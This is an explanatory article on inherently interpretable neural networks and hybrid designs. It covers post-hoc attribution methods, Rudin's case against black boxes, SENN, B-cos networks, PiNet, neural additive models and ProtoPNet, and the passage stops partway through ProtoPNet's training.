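# Inherently interpretable neural networks and hybrids of transparent and opaque components

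## What it means for a network to be interpretable by design

An inherently interpretable neural network produces an explanation of its output as a step of its own computation. At least part of that computation takes a form that a person can read, such as a comparison with stored examples, a list of named properties or a sum of contributions. An ordinary network turns a photograph or a sentence into an answer through millions of multiplications whose intermediate results have no names. Researchers also call inherently interpretable networks self-interpretable, intrinsic or ante-hoc. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, treat these terms as synonyms and sort the designs into five families by whether the explanation consists of attributions, readable functions, concepts, prototypes or rules.

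Few of these networks are readable from end to end. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, point out that often only part of a supposedly transparent model is transparent. For example, a question-answering network may write its steps as a short readable program while the process that generates the program stays hidden. Most such models are therefore hybrids, and it is useful to identify which parts of each one are readable.

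### The encoder and the final layer

A network that names the bird in a photograph receives the photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function, such as replacing negative values with zero. Dozens of these layers, together called the encoder, turn the photograph into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The final layer then computes a score for each species by multiplying each number in the list by its weight for that species and adding up the results. The network predicts the species with the highest score.

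Anyone can check the arithmetic of the final layer, but its inputs are hard to interpret. Training adjusts all the weights together to reduce errors, and nothing in that process makes any one number stand for a red beak or a forked tail. One number may respond to several unrelated things, and a single visible property may be spread over many numbers. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, attributed the difficulty to the fact that deep networks do not break down into intuitive components, and some networks already had more than 200 layers at the time. The encoder is thus an opaque component, a part whose internal computation a person cannot follow. A transparent component is one whose inputs, operation and output a person can read and check. The final layer of an ordinary network falls short of this definition only because a person cannot read its inputs. Sokol and Vogt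 (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, likewise argue that a short linear formula computed on an encoder's output explains very little, even though the formula itself is transparent.

### Explaining a finished network from outside

The usual approach is to leave the network unchanged and compute a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method derives after training. The three methods below give local explanations, which concern one prediction rather than the model's general behaviour. For images, each method produces an attribution map, which scores every part of the input by its estimated contribution to the output.

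Grad-CAM works at the encoder's last convolutional layer, where the numbers still correspond to places in the photograph. That layer holds a stack of small grids, each recording how strongly one learned pattern appears at each place. For a chosen species, Grad-CAM computes how sensitive the score is to the values in each grid and weights the grid by its average sensitivity. It then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero. On VGG and AlexNet, the result is a coarse heat map of 14 × 14 cells.

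*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which needs no access to the network's interior. To explain a network's output for a photograph, LIME divides the image into patches of similar pixels, makes copies with random patches greyed out and runs the network on every copy. It then fits a small linear model to the resulting scores, with more weight on the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. This method cannot explain why a network labels sepia photographs "retro", because the sepia tone is a property of the whole image and not of particular patches.

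Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1951 as a fair way to divide a team's earnings among its members. For an image, the members are patches and the earnings are the network's score. Write $v(S)$ for the score when only the patches in the set $S$ are visible, and $F$ for the set of all patches. The value of patch $i$ is its average contribution over every order in which the patches could appear:

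$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Suppose two patches, a and b, have v(none) = 0, v(a) = 1, v(b) = 0 and v(both) = 3. If a comes first, it adds 1 and b then adds 2. If b comes first, it adds 0 and a then adds 3. The averages are 2 for a and 1 for b, and they sum to the full score of 3. Patch b receives credit although it adds nothing to the score alone, because the rule splits the joint effect of the two patches evenly. A reader cannot tell from the averages that b raises the score only when a is present.

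*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) shows why the Shapley formula is appealing. Among methods that explain a prediction by a sum of feature scores, only Shapley values meet three conditions: the scores add up to the output, an absent feature scores zero, and a feature's score does not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Calculating the values exactly takes a lot of computation, since 20 patches already have more than a million subsets, so the paper's SHAP methods approximate them. Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so these methods also fill the gaps with typical values.

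Much of this approximation disappears for simple components. For a linear model with independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee calculate each Shapley value directly, by multiplying the input's weight by the input's distance from its average. Similarly, when a network averages its last grids and feeds the averages straight into the final layer, Grad-CAM's weights match that layer's own, and its map is a true breakdown of the score before it drops the negative values. In Selvaraju and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, a VGG network rebuilt with this architecture was less accurate, misclassifying 33.4 per cent of images against 30.4 per cent for the original.

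### Faithfulness, coherence and disagreement

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model actually computed. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text whenever its answer is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with these highlights, even though the highlights would not show how the system reached its answers. Human approval therefore does not measure faithfulness. Better tests intervene on the model, for instance by erasing the words an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the prediction changes. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since almost any method has counterexamples.

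Coherence means that similar inputs should get similar explanations, and that different methods should give similar explanations of the same prediction. It is easier to measure than faithfulness, but it is weaker evidence that an explanation is correct, because two methods with the same flaw can produce identical explanations.

In practice, explanation methods often disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 had often run into conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods on tables, text and images. On a news classifier, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to the same word for fewer than one in ten of the top words. On images, LIME and a SHAP variant, which both score patches, shared about 95 per cent of their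 top features, but two methods that use gradients to score single pixels had a rank correlation of 0.001. When the team showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked how they would choose between them, 86 per cent of the answers amounted to a personal rule of thumb or "don't know".

Opaque models probably account for some of this disagreement between methods. Krishna and colleagues found that disagreement on a neural network was similar to or stronger than disagreement on logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. But certain pairs of gradient methods disagreed on both models. A plain gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a feature, while a gradient multiplied by the feature's value more nearly measures what the feature contributed. These quantities differ even in a model a person can read in full, so a transparent component cannot make every pair of methods agree.

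The other reason for doubt is that the explanation is an approximation. LIME's explanation describes the stand-in model, which may fit the network poorly where the network is strongly non-linear. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that LIME's random sampling makes the explanation uncertain.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, developed these doubts into an argument against the whole practice in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019). The paper concerns decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model, so the original would be unnecessary. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases, and the user does not know which. For example, an explanation that agrees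 with the model in 90 per cent of cases misleads the user in the other 10 per cent.

Even a stand-in model that matches the original's outputs perfectly may use different variables. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race, so a stand-in that uses race can reproduce the scores of a system that doesn't. Heat maps can also look almost the same for different classes. In Rudin's example, one network's maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog are nearly identical.

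The dilemma is strongest against stand-in models and weaker against explanations that are partial but true. Sokol and Vogt cite counterfactuals, such as "with less debt, the loan would have gone through", which can be correct about the model while leaving out nearly everything else. Rudin answers that such statements rarely suffice for a high-stakes decision, which shifts the objection from faithfulness to usefulness.

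She also argues that, contrary to common belief, accuracy and interpretability need not trade off. On data about electrical failures in New York, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1 per cent, and larger gains came from interpreting the results and correcting the data. On criminal records from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences performed about as well as COMPAS with its 130-odd inputs. She expects similar results elsewhere because finite data usually permit many different models of nearly equal accuracy, which she calls the Rashomon set, and a large and varied set probably contains a simple model. She therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

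Nearly all of this evidence comes from tables whose columns already have a clear meaning. For images, Rudin relies on networks that compare parts of a photograph with prototypes, which are stored vectors usually tied to training examples. She describes these networks as about as accurate as the ones they were built from.

### The replies

*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) frames the accuracy dispute in terms both sides could accept, saying that interpretability trades off against accuracy when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one. How often this happens has to be measured, and results vary. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews one comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks, in which opaque ensembles performed better by a limited margin, and another on public-policy data, which found no direct trade-off.

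*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (September 2026) replies to Rudin more directly. In its experiments, the opaque model reached an AUC of 0.917, against 0.900 for an additive model that sums one curve per feature. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) Predictors built from the opaque model's post-hoc explanations came close to the model, and the paper concludes that an accurate black box with explanations is a good trade-off. This answers Rudin's point about accuracy, but it is a weaker answer on faithfulness, because a predictor can reproduce a model's outputs in a different way from the model, as in her COMPAS example.

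Interpretable models also take work to build. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) stresses that setting up one with competitive accuracy requires considerable specialist knowledge, and notes that some particle physicists also expect a loss of performance. Rudin accepts that the work is necessary, but considers it minor compared with the harm of a flawed decision about someone's liberty.

A different objection is that nobody has settled what "interpretable" means. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found several meanings in use. It can mean that a person can work through the entire model by hand, understand each part, or only prove things about how training behaves. A linear model with thousands of inputs, or a very deep decision tree, fails the first test and may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Sokol and Vogt add that interpretability depends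 on the audience. They cite a study in which people shown a decision tree tended to pick the root feature as the most important, which is not necessarily correct. Rudin herself denies that an all-purpose definition is possible.

In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) define a model as interpretable to a user if running it and translating its output into the user's terms always gives the same result as translating the input first and letting the user reason from there. Checking this for every possible input is infeasible, since even an image of 10 × 10 black-or-white pixels has 2^100 possible states, roughly 10^30. They instead compress the input into a small set of concepts, which are properties with human names, and run the check on those.

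Under any definition, a network can be labeled "inherently interpretable" without being so. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the claim should be verified with the same tests that apply to post-hoc methods. They cite the example of attention, the weights with which a language network combines information from different words. Researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later studies cast doubt on their faithfulness.

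### Three ways to join transparent and opaque components

Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) offer a practical criterion in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. The network must use the readable part to compute its output, so that changing that part changes the output. Hybrid models meet this criterion to different degrees, depending on how they connect their parts.

In a series hybrid, the transparent component computes the output using only what the opaque component produces. The prediction for an input x is f(g(x)), where g is the opaque encoder and f is the readable predictor. For example, an encoder scores properties such as "striped chest", and a final layer computes the species from those scores. A user can check the final step exactly but cannot see how the encoder computed its score for the chest.

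A side-by-side hybrid adds an opaque path to the output. The prediction becomes f(c, z), where c holds the named scores and z holds unnamed values. In the bird classifier, for example, a few dozen unlabelled encoder values could also enter the final layer. Gao and colleagues still count such designs as interpretable, though they concede that the extra path sacrifices some fidelity to improve performance.

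Routing hybrids, as *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (Ferry and Laberge, 2023) describes them, use a gate to assign each input to either an interpretable or a complex component. For example, a short rule might decide every case with more than three prior offences and leave the rest to an opaque model. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) measures the transparency of such a system by its coverage, the share of inputs that the interpretable component decides. The explanation is exact for those inputs, but users still need post-hoc methods to explain the rest.

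Madsen and colleagues observe that post-hoc methods often work on intrinsically interpretable models too, and that agreement between the built-in and post-hoc explanations is some evidence for both. In a hybrid, a post-hoc method can explain a transparent component alone or the whole path from pixels to answer.

### The bird photographs

Many experiments on these designs use the Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 data set, or CUB. It contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, annotated for 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, such as belly colour. *CUB 200 2011*, the technical report on the data set, describes how the data set's makers collected the photographs from Flickr and paid several workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small tasks, to check each one.

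Bird species suit the purpose because they often differ in small, nameable details. The attributes provide ready-made concepts, and the data set also marks the locations of 15 body parts, so researchers can test whether a score for the beak actually depends on the beak. Caltech, which hosts the data, warns that some of the photographs also appear in ImageNet. An encoder trained on ImageNet may therefore have trained on some of the test photographs, which can inflate the measured accuracy of both opaque and interpretable models.

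## Networks whose output is a readable sum: SENN, B-cos and PiNet

A linear model is easy to explain because its output is a sum of features times fixed weights, which shows what each feature contributed. Fixed weights work poorly for photographs because the same pixel may show a beak in one picture and sky in the next. Several designs keep the sum but use a deep network to compute new weights for every input. The contributions still add up to the output, but the network that computes the weights is opaque. How much the list of contributions explains depends on what else constrains the weights. Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, uses a similar sum over concepts.

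### SENN and its stability penalty

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, introduced the self-explaining neural network, or SENN. Its basic form is

$$f(x) = \theta(x)\cdot h(x) = \sum_{i} \theta_i(x)\,h_i(x)$$

The function h turns the input x into a short list of features, and θ computes a weight for each feature. The explanation of a prediction is this list with its weights. For tabular data, h can return the columns unchanged, so that h(x) = x. For images, SENN learns the features during training. A decoder has to rebuild the image from them, so they must retain most of its content, and a sparsity penalty limits how many are active at once. The user works out what a feature means by looking at the training images that score highest on it. In a SENN trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, one feature responded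 mainly to diagonal strokes and another to stylised 2s.

The formula alone does not make a network interpretable, because any function can be written this way. Wherever the first feature is not zero, setting its weight to f(x) divided by that feature and all the other weights to zero gives a sum exactly equal to f(x). Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that without further constraints their model is no more interpretable than any other deep network, and *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), an overview of the field, repeats the point.

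Suppose that h(x) = x and that two networks both compute 2x₁ + x₂ in the region around two similar inputs, A = (1.0, 1.0) and B = (1.1, 1.0). The networks differ only in their weights:

| Network | Weights at A | Output at A | Weights at B | Output at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | (2, 1) | 2 + 1 = 3 | (2, 1) | 2.2 + 1 = 3.2 |
| Unstable | (3, 0) | 3 + 0 = 3 | (0, 3.2) | 0 + 3.2 = 3.2 |

The predictions are identical and every sum is exact. But the unstable network's explanation moves all the credit from feature 1 to feature 2 after a small rise in feature 1. Its weight of zero for feature 1 at B is also misleading about what would change the prediction, because feature 1 is the only difference between A and B and accounts for the whole rise of 0.2.

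SENN's training discourages such weights with a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_\theta = \bigl\lVert \nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^{\top} J_x^h(x) \bigr\rVert$$

Here ∇ₓf is the gradient of the output, and J measures how fast each feature changes with each input. The penalty is zero when the output responds to a small change exactly as it would if the weights were constant. In the example, J has no effect and the gradient is (2, 1) at both inputs. The stable weights match the gradient, so their penalty is zero, while the unstable weights have a penalty of about 1.41 at A and 2.97 at B. Training minimises the prediction error plus λ times the penalty, so a larger λ favours stable weights over accuracy.

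On easy data, SENN lost little accuracy. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola report 99.11 per cent accuracy on MNIST without the penalty and 98.7 per cent with the penalty at its strongest setting. On the COMPAS data about reoffending, SENN reached 82.02 per cent, against 78.54 for logistic regression. It reached only 78.56 per cent on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, though Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider this normal for a network of its size. *Q-SENN* (2023), which proposes a successor, describes the original as inaccurate and unsuited to anything more complex than MNIST.

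To measure stability, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched the neighbourhood of each input for the point where the explanation changed most. SENN's explanations were consistently more stable than those of LIME, SHAP and several gradient methods. This is partly because SENN is trained with a penalty on almost the same quantity that the test measures. But the post-hoc methods were indeed unstable, since noise that changed a digit classifier's predicted probability by no more than 0.0001 visibly changed their explanations.

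The penalty also covers only very similar inputs, because it compares the weights with the gradient, which describes just the immediate surroundings of a point. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2019) criticises SENN for this, arguing that such a local approximation often differs from an explanation fitted to a wider neighbourhood.

### B-cos networks

SENN needs a separate network to produce its weights, but in a B-cos network, introduced in *B-cos Networks* (2022), the weights come from the layers themselves. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) extended the design to most modern image architectures.

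An ordinary unit in a network computes the product w·x, which equals the length of w times the length of x times the cosine of the angle between them. A B-cos unit scales its weights to length 1, written ŵ, and multiplies the result by a further power of the cosine:

$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = \hat{w}\cdot x \;\times\; \lvert\cos(x,\hat{w})\rvert^{\,B-1}$$

For example, if ŵ = (0.6, 0.8) and B = 2, the input (3, 4) points in the same direction as ŵ, so the cosine is 1 and the output is 5, the full length of the input. The input (5, 0) is equally long, but its cosine with ŵ is 0.6 and its dot product with ŵ is 3, so the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. This is still a weighted sum of the input, with weights 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48), because 0.36 × 5 + 0.48 × 0 = 1.8. The weights depend on the input only through the cosine.

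The same holds for every unit in a layer, so each layer multiplies its input a by a matrix W̃(a). Since each layer's output is the next layer's input, the whole network computes

$$f(x) = \tilde{W}_L(a_L)\cdots\tilde{W}_2(a_2)\,\tilde{W}_1(x)\,x = W(x)\,x$$

A product of matrices is a matrix, so W(x) summarises the entire network for that input. A pixel's contribution to a class score is its value times its entry in that class's row of W(x), and these contributions sum to the score. Any constant added inside a layer would leave a remainder b(x) that can't be attributed to any pixel, so B-cos networks drop these constants. Attention layers fit the scheme because they also multiply their inputs by a matrix that depends on the inputs. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, are a partial exception because Böhle and colleagues keep the codes that mark each patch's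 position. The sum over the image doesn't include these codes' contributions.

B-cos differs from ordinary networks in that training pushes its weights to align with its inputs. A unit reaches its maximum output only when its weights point in the direction of its input, so training that raises the score of the correct class also pulls the weights towards patterns typical of that class. When Böhle and colleagues display the relevant row of W(x) as a picture, it resembles the object. An ordinary network's output also equals W(x)x exactly for every input if the network has no added constants and its only non-linear step replaces negative values with zero. Its W(x) is its gradient, so it would incur no SENN penalty at almost any point, but Böhle and colleagues note that people generally cannot make sense of such matrices.

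A higher B strengthens the alignment but lowers accuracy somewhat. On CIFAR-10, raising B from 1.25 to 2.5 reduced accuracy from 93.8 to 92.4 per cent, while the explanations located objects better. To measure how well explanations located objects, Böhle and colleagues joined images of different classes into a grid and computed the share of the positive contribution to each class that fell in the correct cell. Their strongest models exceeded 80 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. In *B-cosification* (2024), Arya, Rao and colleagues converted existing image networks, including the image-and-text model CLIP, into B-cos networks using a fraction of the compute needed to train from scratch.

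Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, applied the conversion to BERT, a language model from 2018, and two similar models. Accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point on news topics and on hate speech, and by 4.2 points on film reviews. To test faithfulness, they masked the words that an explanation ranked highest and measured the average drop in the predicted class's probability. A larger drop, in percentage points, suggests a more faithful explanation:

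| Explanation | News topics | Film reviews | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME on ordinary BERT | 44.95 | 51.45 | 22.64 |
| LIME on B-cos BERT | 57.99 | 70.05 | 40.84 |
| Shapley sampling on ordinary BERT | 43.96 | 58.29 | 44.86 |
| Shapley sampling on B-cos BERT | 15.90 | 35.95 | 39.60 |
| Built-in B-cos explanation | 64.22 | 75.33 | 59.66 |

The built-in explanation did best on all three data sets. Among the post-hoc methods, LIME did better on the more readable B-cos model than on ordinary BERT, but Shapley sampling, which estimates Shapley values from random orderings of the words, did much worse. On news topics, the two methods were almost level on ordinary BERT but 42 points apart on the B-cos model. Scores for different models are only roughly comparable, because masking words may affect one model more than the other.

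Wang and colleagues' claim that the built-in explanations are consistently more faithful is slightly too strong. In a second test, they joined text segments from different classes and checked whether the credit for each class went to its own segment. The built-in explanation won on two data sets, but on film reviews it scored 70.27, below the 71.29 for Shapley sampling on ordinary BERT. Five annotators with backgrounds in computer science or computational linguistics also rated the B-cos explanations as easier to understand and closer to their own reasoning, which is evidence of plausibility.

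In *B-cos GNNs* (May 2026), Groß, Solanki and Wolf applied the design to graph networks, which pass information along the links between the nodes of a graph. For one task, they cut images of MNIST digits into patches and linked the neighbouring ones. The B-cos network scored 0.93 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, against 0.86 to 0.90 for ordinary graph networks. On two sets of real molecules it lost accuracy, scoring 0.72 against 0.80 and 0.73 against 0.79. They also compared the highest-ranked patches with the patches that contain the digit. The overlap was 0.91 for B-cos and 0.63 for the best post-hoc method. Groß and colleagues point out that this measures plausibility, not faithfulness. A high overlap is also easy to achieve, since a map that marked every bright patch would score 1.

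### PiNet and explanatory alignment

Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, argue that neither B-cos networks nor SENNs with learned features give aligned explanations. They call an explanation aligned if the model computes it first and then makes the prediction by combining it with the features in one simple operation, and if the features have an unambiguous meaning. A B-cos network fails the first condition because W(x) appears only when someone multiplies out the layers. A SENN with learned features fails the second because different people may describe those features differently. Lobet and Chiaromonte add that if the learned features did have a clear meaning, fixed weights would be enough.

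In their own design, the pointwise-interpretable network or PiNet, an encoder compresses the image and a decoder expands the result into a map π(x) with one weight per pixel. The last layer multiplies this map by features z that the designer has chosen, usually the original pixels, and adds up the products:

$$y = a + \sum_d \pi_d(x)\,z_d$$

To compare PiNet with Grad-CAM, Lobet and Chiaromonte generated ToyShapes, a set of grey images in which each quadrant may hold a square, a triangle or a circle. The task is to detect whether an image contains a triangle. Because software drew the images, the researchers knew exactly which pixels belonged to triangles. They trained 30 PiNets of each variant and, for Grad-CAM, 30 ordinary networks with the same encoder. Each run used 1,000 images, a fifth of them for validation, and the test set had another 1,000. The detection score is the share of triangle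 pixels the map highlights multiplied by the share of other pixels it leaves dark.

Lobet and Chiaromonte plot these scores instead of tabulating them, but the order is clear. On the unmodified maps, even a simplified PiNet that only adds up its weights tended to beat Grad-CAM. When the researchers converted each map to black and white at the best possible cut-off, the standard PiNet did slightly worse than Grad-CAM. Averaging ten PiNets brought the scores about level, as did penalising a PiNet when its map changed after it received only the highlighted part of the image. Finding the best cut-off requires knowing the true triangle pixels, which users rarely do, so the comparison of unmodified maps is closer to ordinary use. PiNets that were also trained on 25 true maps scored close to perfect, but this comparison is unequal because Grad-CAM received no such help.

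In one variant with a poorly chosen decoder, PiNets still classified the images accurately, but their maps looked random. The encoder had evidently computed the class and passed it through the decoder as a set of weights with the right total. These maps fully meet the definition of alignment, because the network computed them first and then used them in a single sum. Lobet and Chiaromonte conclude that alignment has to come with other properties, such as capturing the relevant signal.

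A more demanding training target can supply part of that constraint. On satellite images of floods, a PiNet was trained to predict only how many pixels in each image were water, dry land or unusable (because of cloud, for example), while a conventional network was trained to label every pixel. The overlap between predicted and true water was 0.256 for the PiNet and 0.332 for the conventional network. For dry land, the two were nearly equal, at 0.819 and 0.814. The PiNet learned a usable map from one total per class for each image, although this version adds up its weights without multiplying them by the pixels.

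### Hypernetworks that write a linear model for each input

A hypernetwork is a network whose output is the set of weights of another model. Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka (2024), in *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data*, trained one to write a linear model for each row of a table:

$$f(x) = \sum_m w_m(x)\,x_m + w_0(x)$$

This is close to SENN with h(x) = x, but it has a penalty that keeps the weights small instead of the stability penalty. The formula also contains a term, w₀(x), that varies with the input but isn't tied to any feature. This term can account for much of the prediction. The corresponding term in a PiNet is constant, and a B-cos network has none.

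On 35 classification data sets, the design was not significantly less accurate than an ordinary network of the same architecture or than CatBoost, a strong decision-tree method. Kadra and colleagues state that the hypernetwork learns on its own to generate similar models for neighbouring rows. They tested this by applying each row's linear model to its nearest neighbours from every class. The models classified 84 per cent correctly with 10 neighbours and 77 per cent with 100 or more. Because they misclassify about one in six close neighbours, each describes only a small region, and the design has no stability penalty to guarantee even that.

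### Exact sums and opaque weights

A network that computes x₁ × x₂ outputs 6 at the input (2, 3), and the weights (3, 0), (0, 2) and (1.5, 1) all produce exact sums. They credit the two features with 6 and 0, with 0 and 6, or with 3 each. If the network uses (3, 0), feature 2 receives no credit, yet setting it to zero would reduce the output to zero, because the network used feature 2 to compute the weight of feature 1. The list of credits correctly describes the last step but is a poor guide to how the output depends on the input. SENN's penalty does not settle which weights are right, because the gradient is (3, 2), which matches none of them. Training could reduce the penalty to zero only by replacing the product with a different function.

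Kadra and colleagues calculate a feature's contribution as the change in the output when the feature is set to zero and the weights are held fixed, but changing the feature also changes the weights. On synthetic data with a linear pattern, their built-in explanations scored 0.987 on a measure of faithfulness that correlates each feature's score with its effect on the output. Kernel SHAP, applied to an ordinary network, scored 0.981. On non-linear data, the built-in score fell to 0.621, while Kernel SHAP scored 0.970. The shifting weights are a likely reason for the drop. But on another measure, infidelity, the built-in explanations were best or tied for best on all three data sets.

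A test can also hide the problem. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola checked SENN's faithfulness by setting one weight to zero at a time, which they consider more reliable than blanking out pixels. This avoids unnatural images, but it tests only the final sum and not θ, the network that computes the weights.

In a collapsed B-cos network, the multiplication W(x)x is fully interpretable, but the computation that produces W(x) is not. *COMIX* (2025), which builds a prototype method on B-cos networks, therefore overstates the case when it calls the collapsed network fully interpretable. Wang and colleagues found that 49 per cent of the test comments containing the word "black" in the hate-speech data were labelled toxic. Ordinary BERT classified 53 per cent of these comments as toxic, while B-cos BERT classified 57 per cent as toxic at the recommended B of 1.5 and 74 per cent at 2.5. A B-cos explanation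 can show that "black" raised a particular comment's score, which is useful for finding the bias. But to learn why the word received a large weight in one comment and a small one in another, a person would have to follow the cosines through every layer. Ji and colleagues warn more generally that contributions a network computes explicitly may still reflect spurious correlations or interactions between features.

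### Neural additive models

Neural additive models avoid the problem by restricting what each network receives. Every feature has its own small network, which sees that feature and nothing else:

$$f(x) = g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) + \dots + g_N(x_N) + \phi_0$$

When each feature has its own small network, two inputs with the same value for a feature must get the same contribution from it, as Ji and colleagues point out. In SENN, B-cos and PiNet the contribution can differ, because the weight depends on the rest of the input. The small networks are as opaque inside as any others, but each is a function of one number, so a person can plot it over its whole range. Together, the plots describe the model completely. For example, the age curve shows how a patient's risk score would change at a different age, whatever the patient's other values.

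Such a model cannot represent x₁ × x₂, or any other case in which the effect of one feature depends on another. In Kadra and colleagues' comparison on 18 data sets with two classes, neural additive models were significantly less accurate than the hypernetwork. Designers can add terms for pairs of features, which a person can still view as heat maps, but a table with 100 columns has 4,950 pairs, so most extensions keep only a few. Adding pairs also makes it ambiguous again how much each feature contributes, since a pair's term can absorb an effect that belongs to one feature alone. Some versions impose an extra condition to prevent this.

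Additive models work best on tables, where a column such as age means the same thing in every row. In a photograph, a pixel's meaning depends on the pixels around it, so a model that summed a separate curve for each pixel could not distinguish a beak from a twig of the same colour.

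## ProtoPNet: classifying images by comparing parts with stored examples

For photographs, a readable sum needs larger pieces than single pixels. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet, which compares patches of a new photograph with prototypes from the training photographs. When the network classifies birds, a close match adds points to the prototype's species, and an explanation has the form "this head looks like that head of a clay-coloured sparrow". Rudin, a co-author, relies on ProtoPNet in her case for interpretable image models.

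### From photograph to class score

The encoder consists of the convolutional layers of an ordinary image network, such as a VGG or a ResNet, plus two small extra layers. It turns a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into a grid of 7 × 7 cells. Each cell holds a patch vector, a list of 128 to 512 numbers that describes roughly one region of the photograph. A prototype is a vector of the same length. The network for CUB has ten prototypes for each of the 200 species, 2,000 in all.

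For each prototype p, the network computes the squared distance to every patch vector z and converts it into a similarity:

$$d^2 = \lVert z - p\rVert^2, \qquad s = \log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon}$$

The constant ε keeps the similarity finite when the distance is zero. With ε = 0.0001, an exact match scores 9.21, a squared distance of 0.01 scores 4.61, and the similarity approaches zero as the distance grows. The network keeps only the largest of a prototype's 49 similarities, so a matching part counts wherever it appears in the photograph. For each species, a linear layer then multiplies each prototype's similarity by a weight specific to that species and adds up the products.

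Suppose a network has only two prototypes, the head of a clay-coloured sparrow and the head of a Brewer's sparrow. In a new photograph, the patch closest to the clay-coloured head lies at a squared distance of 0.1, and the patch closest to the Brewer's head lies at a squared distance of 2. The similarities are log(1.1/0.1001) = 2.40 and log(3/2.0001) = 0.41. With invented weights, the scores are:

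| Species | From the clay-coloured head | From the Brewer's head | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clay-coloured sparrow | 1.2 × 2.40 = 2.88 | −0.1 × 0.41 = −0.04 | 2.84 |
| Brewer's sparrow | −0.1 × 2.40 = −0.24 | 1.0 × 0.41 = 0.41 | 0.17 |

Converting the scores into probabilities in the standard way gives the clay-coloured sparrow 94 per cent. A person can check all of this arithmetic. But the encoder produced both vectors in each comparison, and nobody can see why one pair lies 0.1 apart and the other 2. ProtoPNet is therefore a series hybrid that is opaque up to the distances and transparent after them.

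### Three training stages

In the first stage, training adjusts the encoder and the prototypes together. The final layer stays fixed, with a weight of 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between a prototype and every other species. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{classification error} + \lambda_1\,\overline{d^2_{\text{own}}} - \lambda_2\,\overline{d^2_{\text{other}}}$$

For each training photograph, d²_own is the smallest squared distance between one of its patches and a prototype of its own species, and d²_other is the smallest squared distance between one of its patches and a prototype of another species. The bars denote averages over all training photographs. For a photograph of a sparrow, the λ₁ term pulls at least one patch towards a sparrow prototype, and the λ₂ term pushes all patches away from the prototypes of other species.

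The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from a training photograph of the same species, so the user can look at the patch it came from. Before projection, a prototype is a point in the encoder's space that may not correspond to any picture. An earlier prototype network, which Rudin also co-authored, used a decoder to draw its prototypes, but Chen and colleagues note that the decoder failed to produce realistic pictures when trained on natural images. Projection also distinguishes ProtoPNet from a post-hoc search for pictures that activate some part of a trained network, because ProtoPNet's final score depends on the distance to the stored patch.

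Moving the prototypes changes the computation and could change predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction survives if projection moves the prototypes only slightly and the leading class is at least 2Δ ahead, where

$$\Delta = m'\log\bigl((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\bigr)$$

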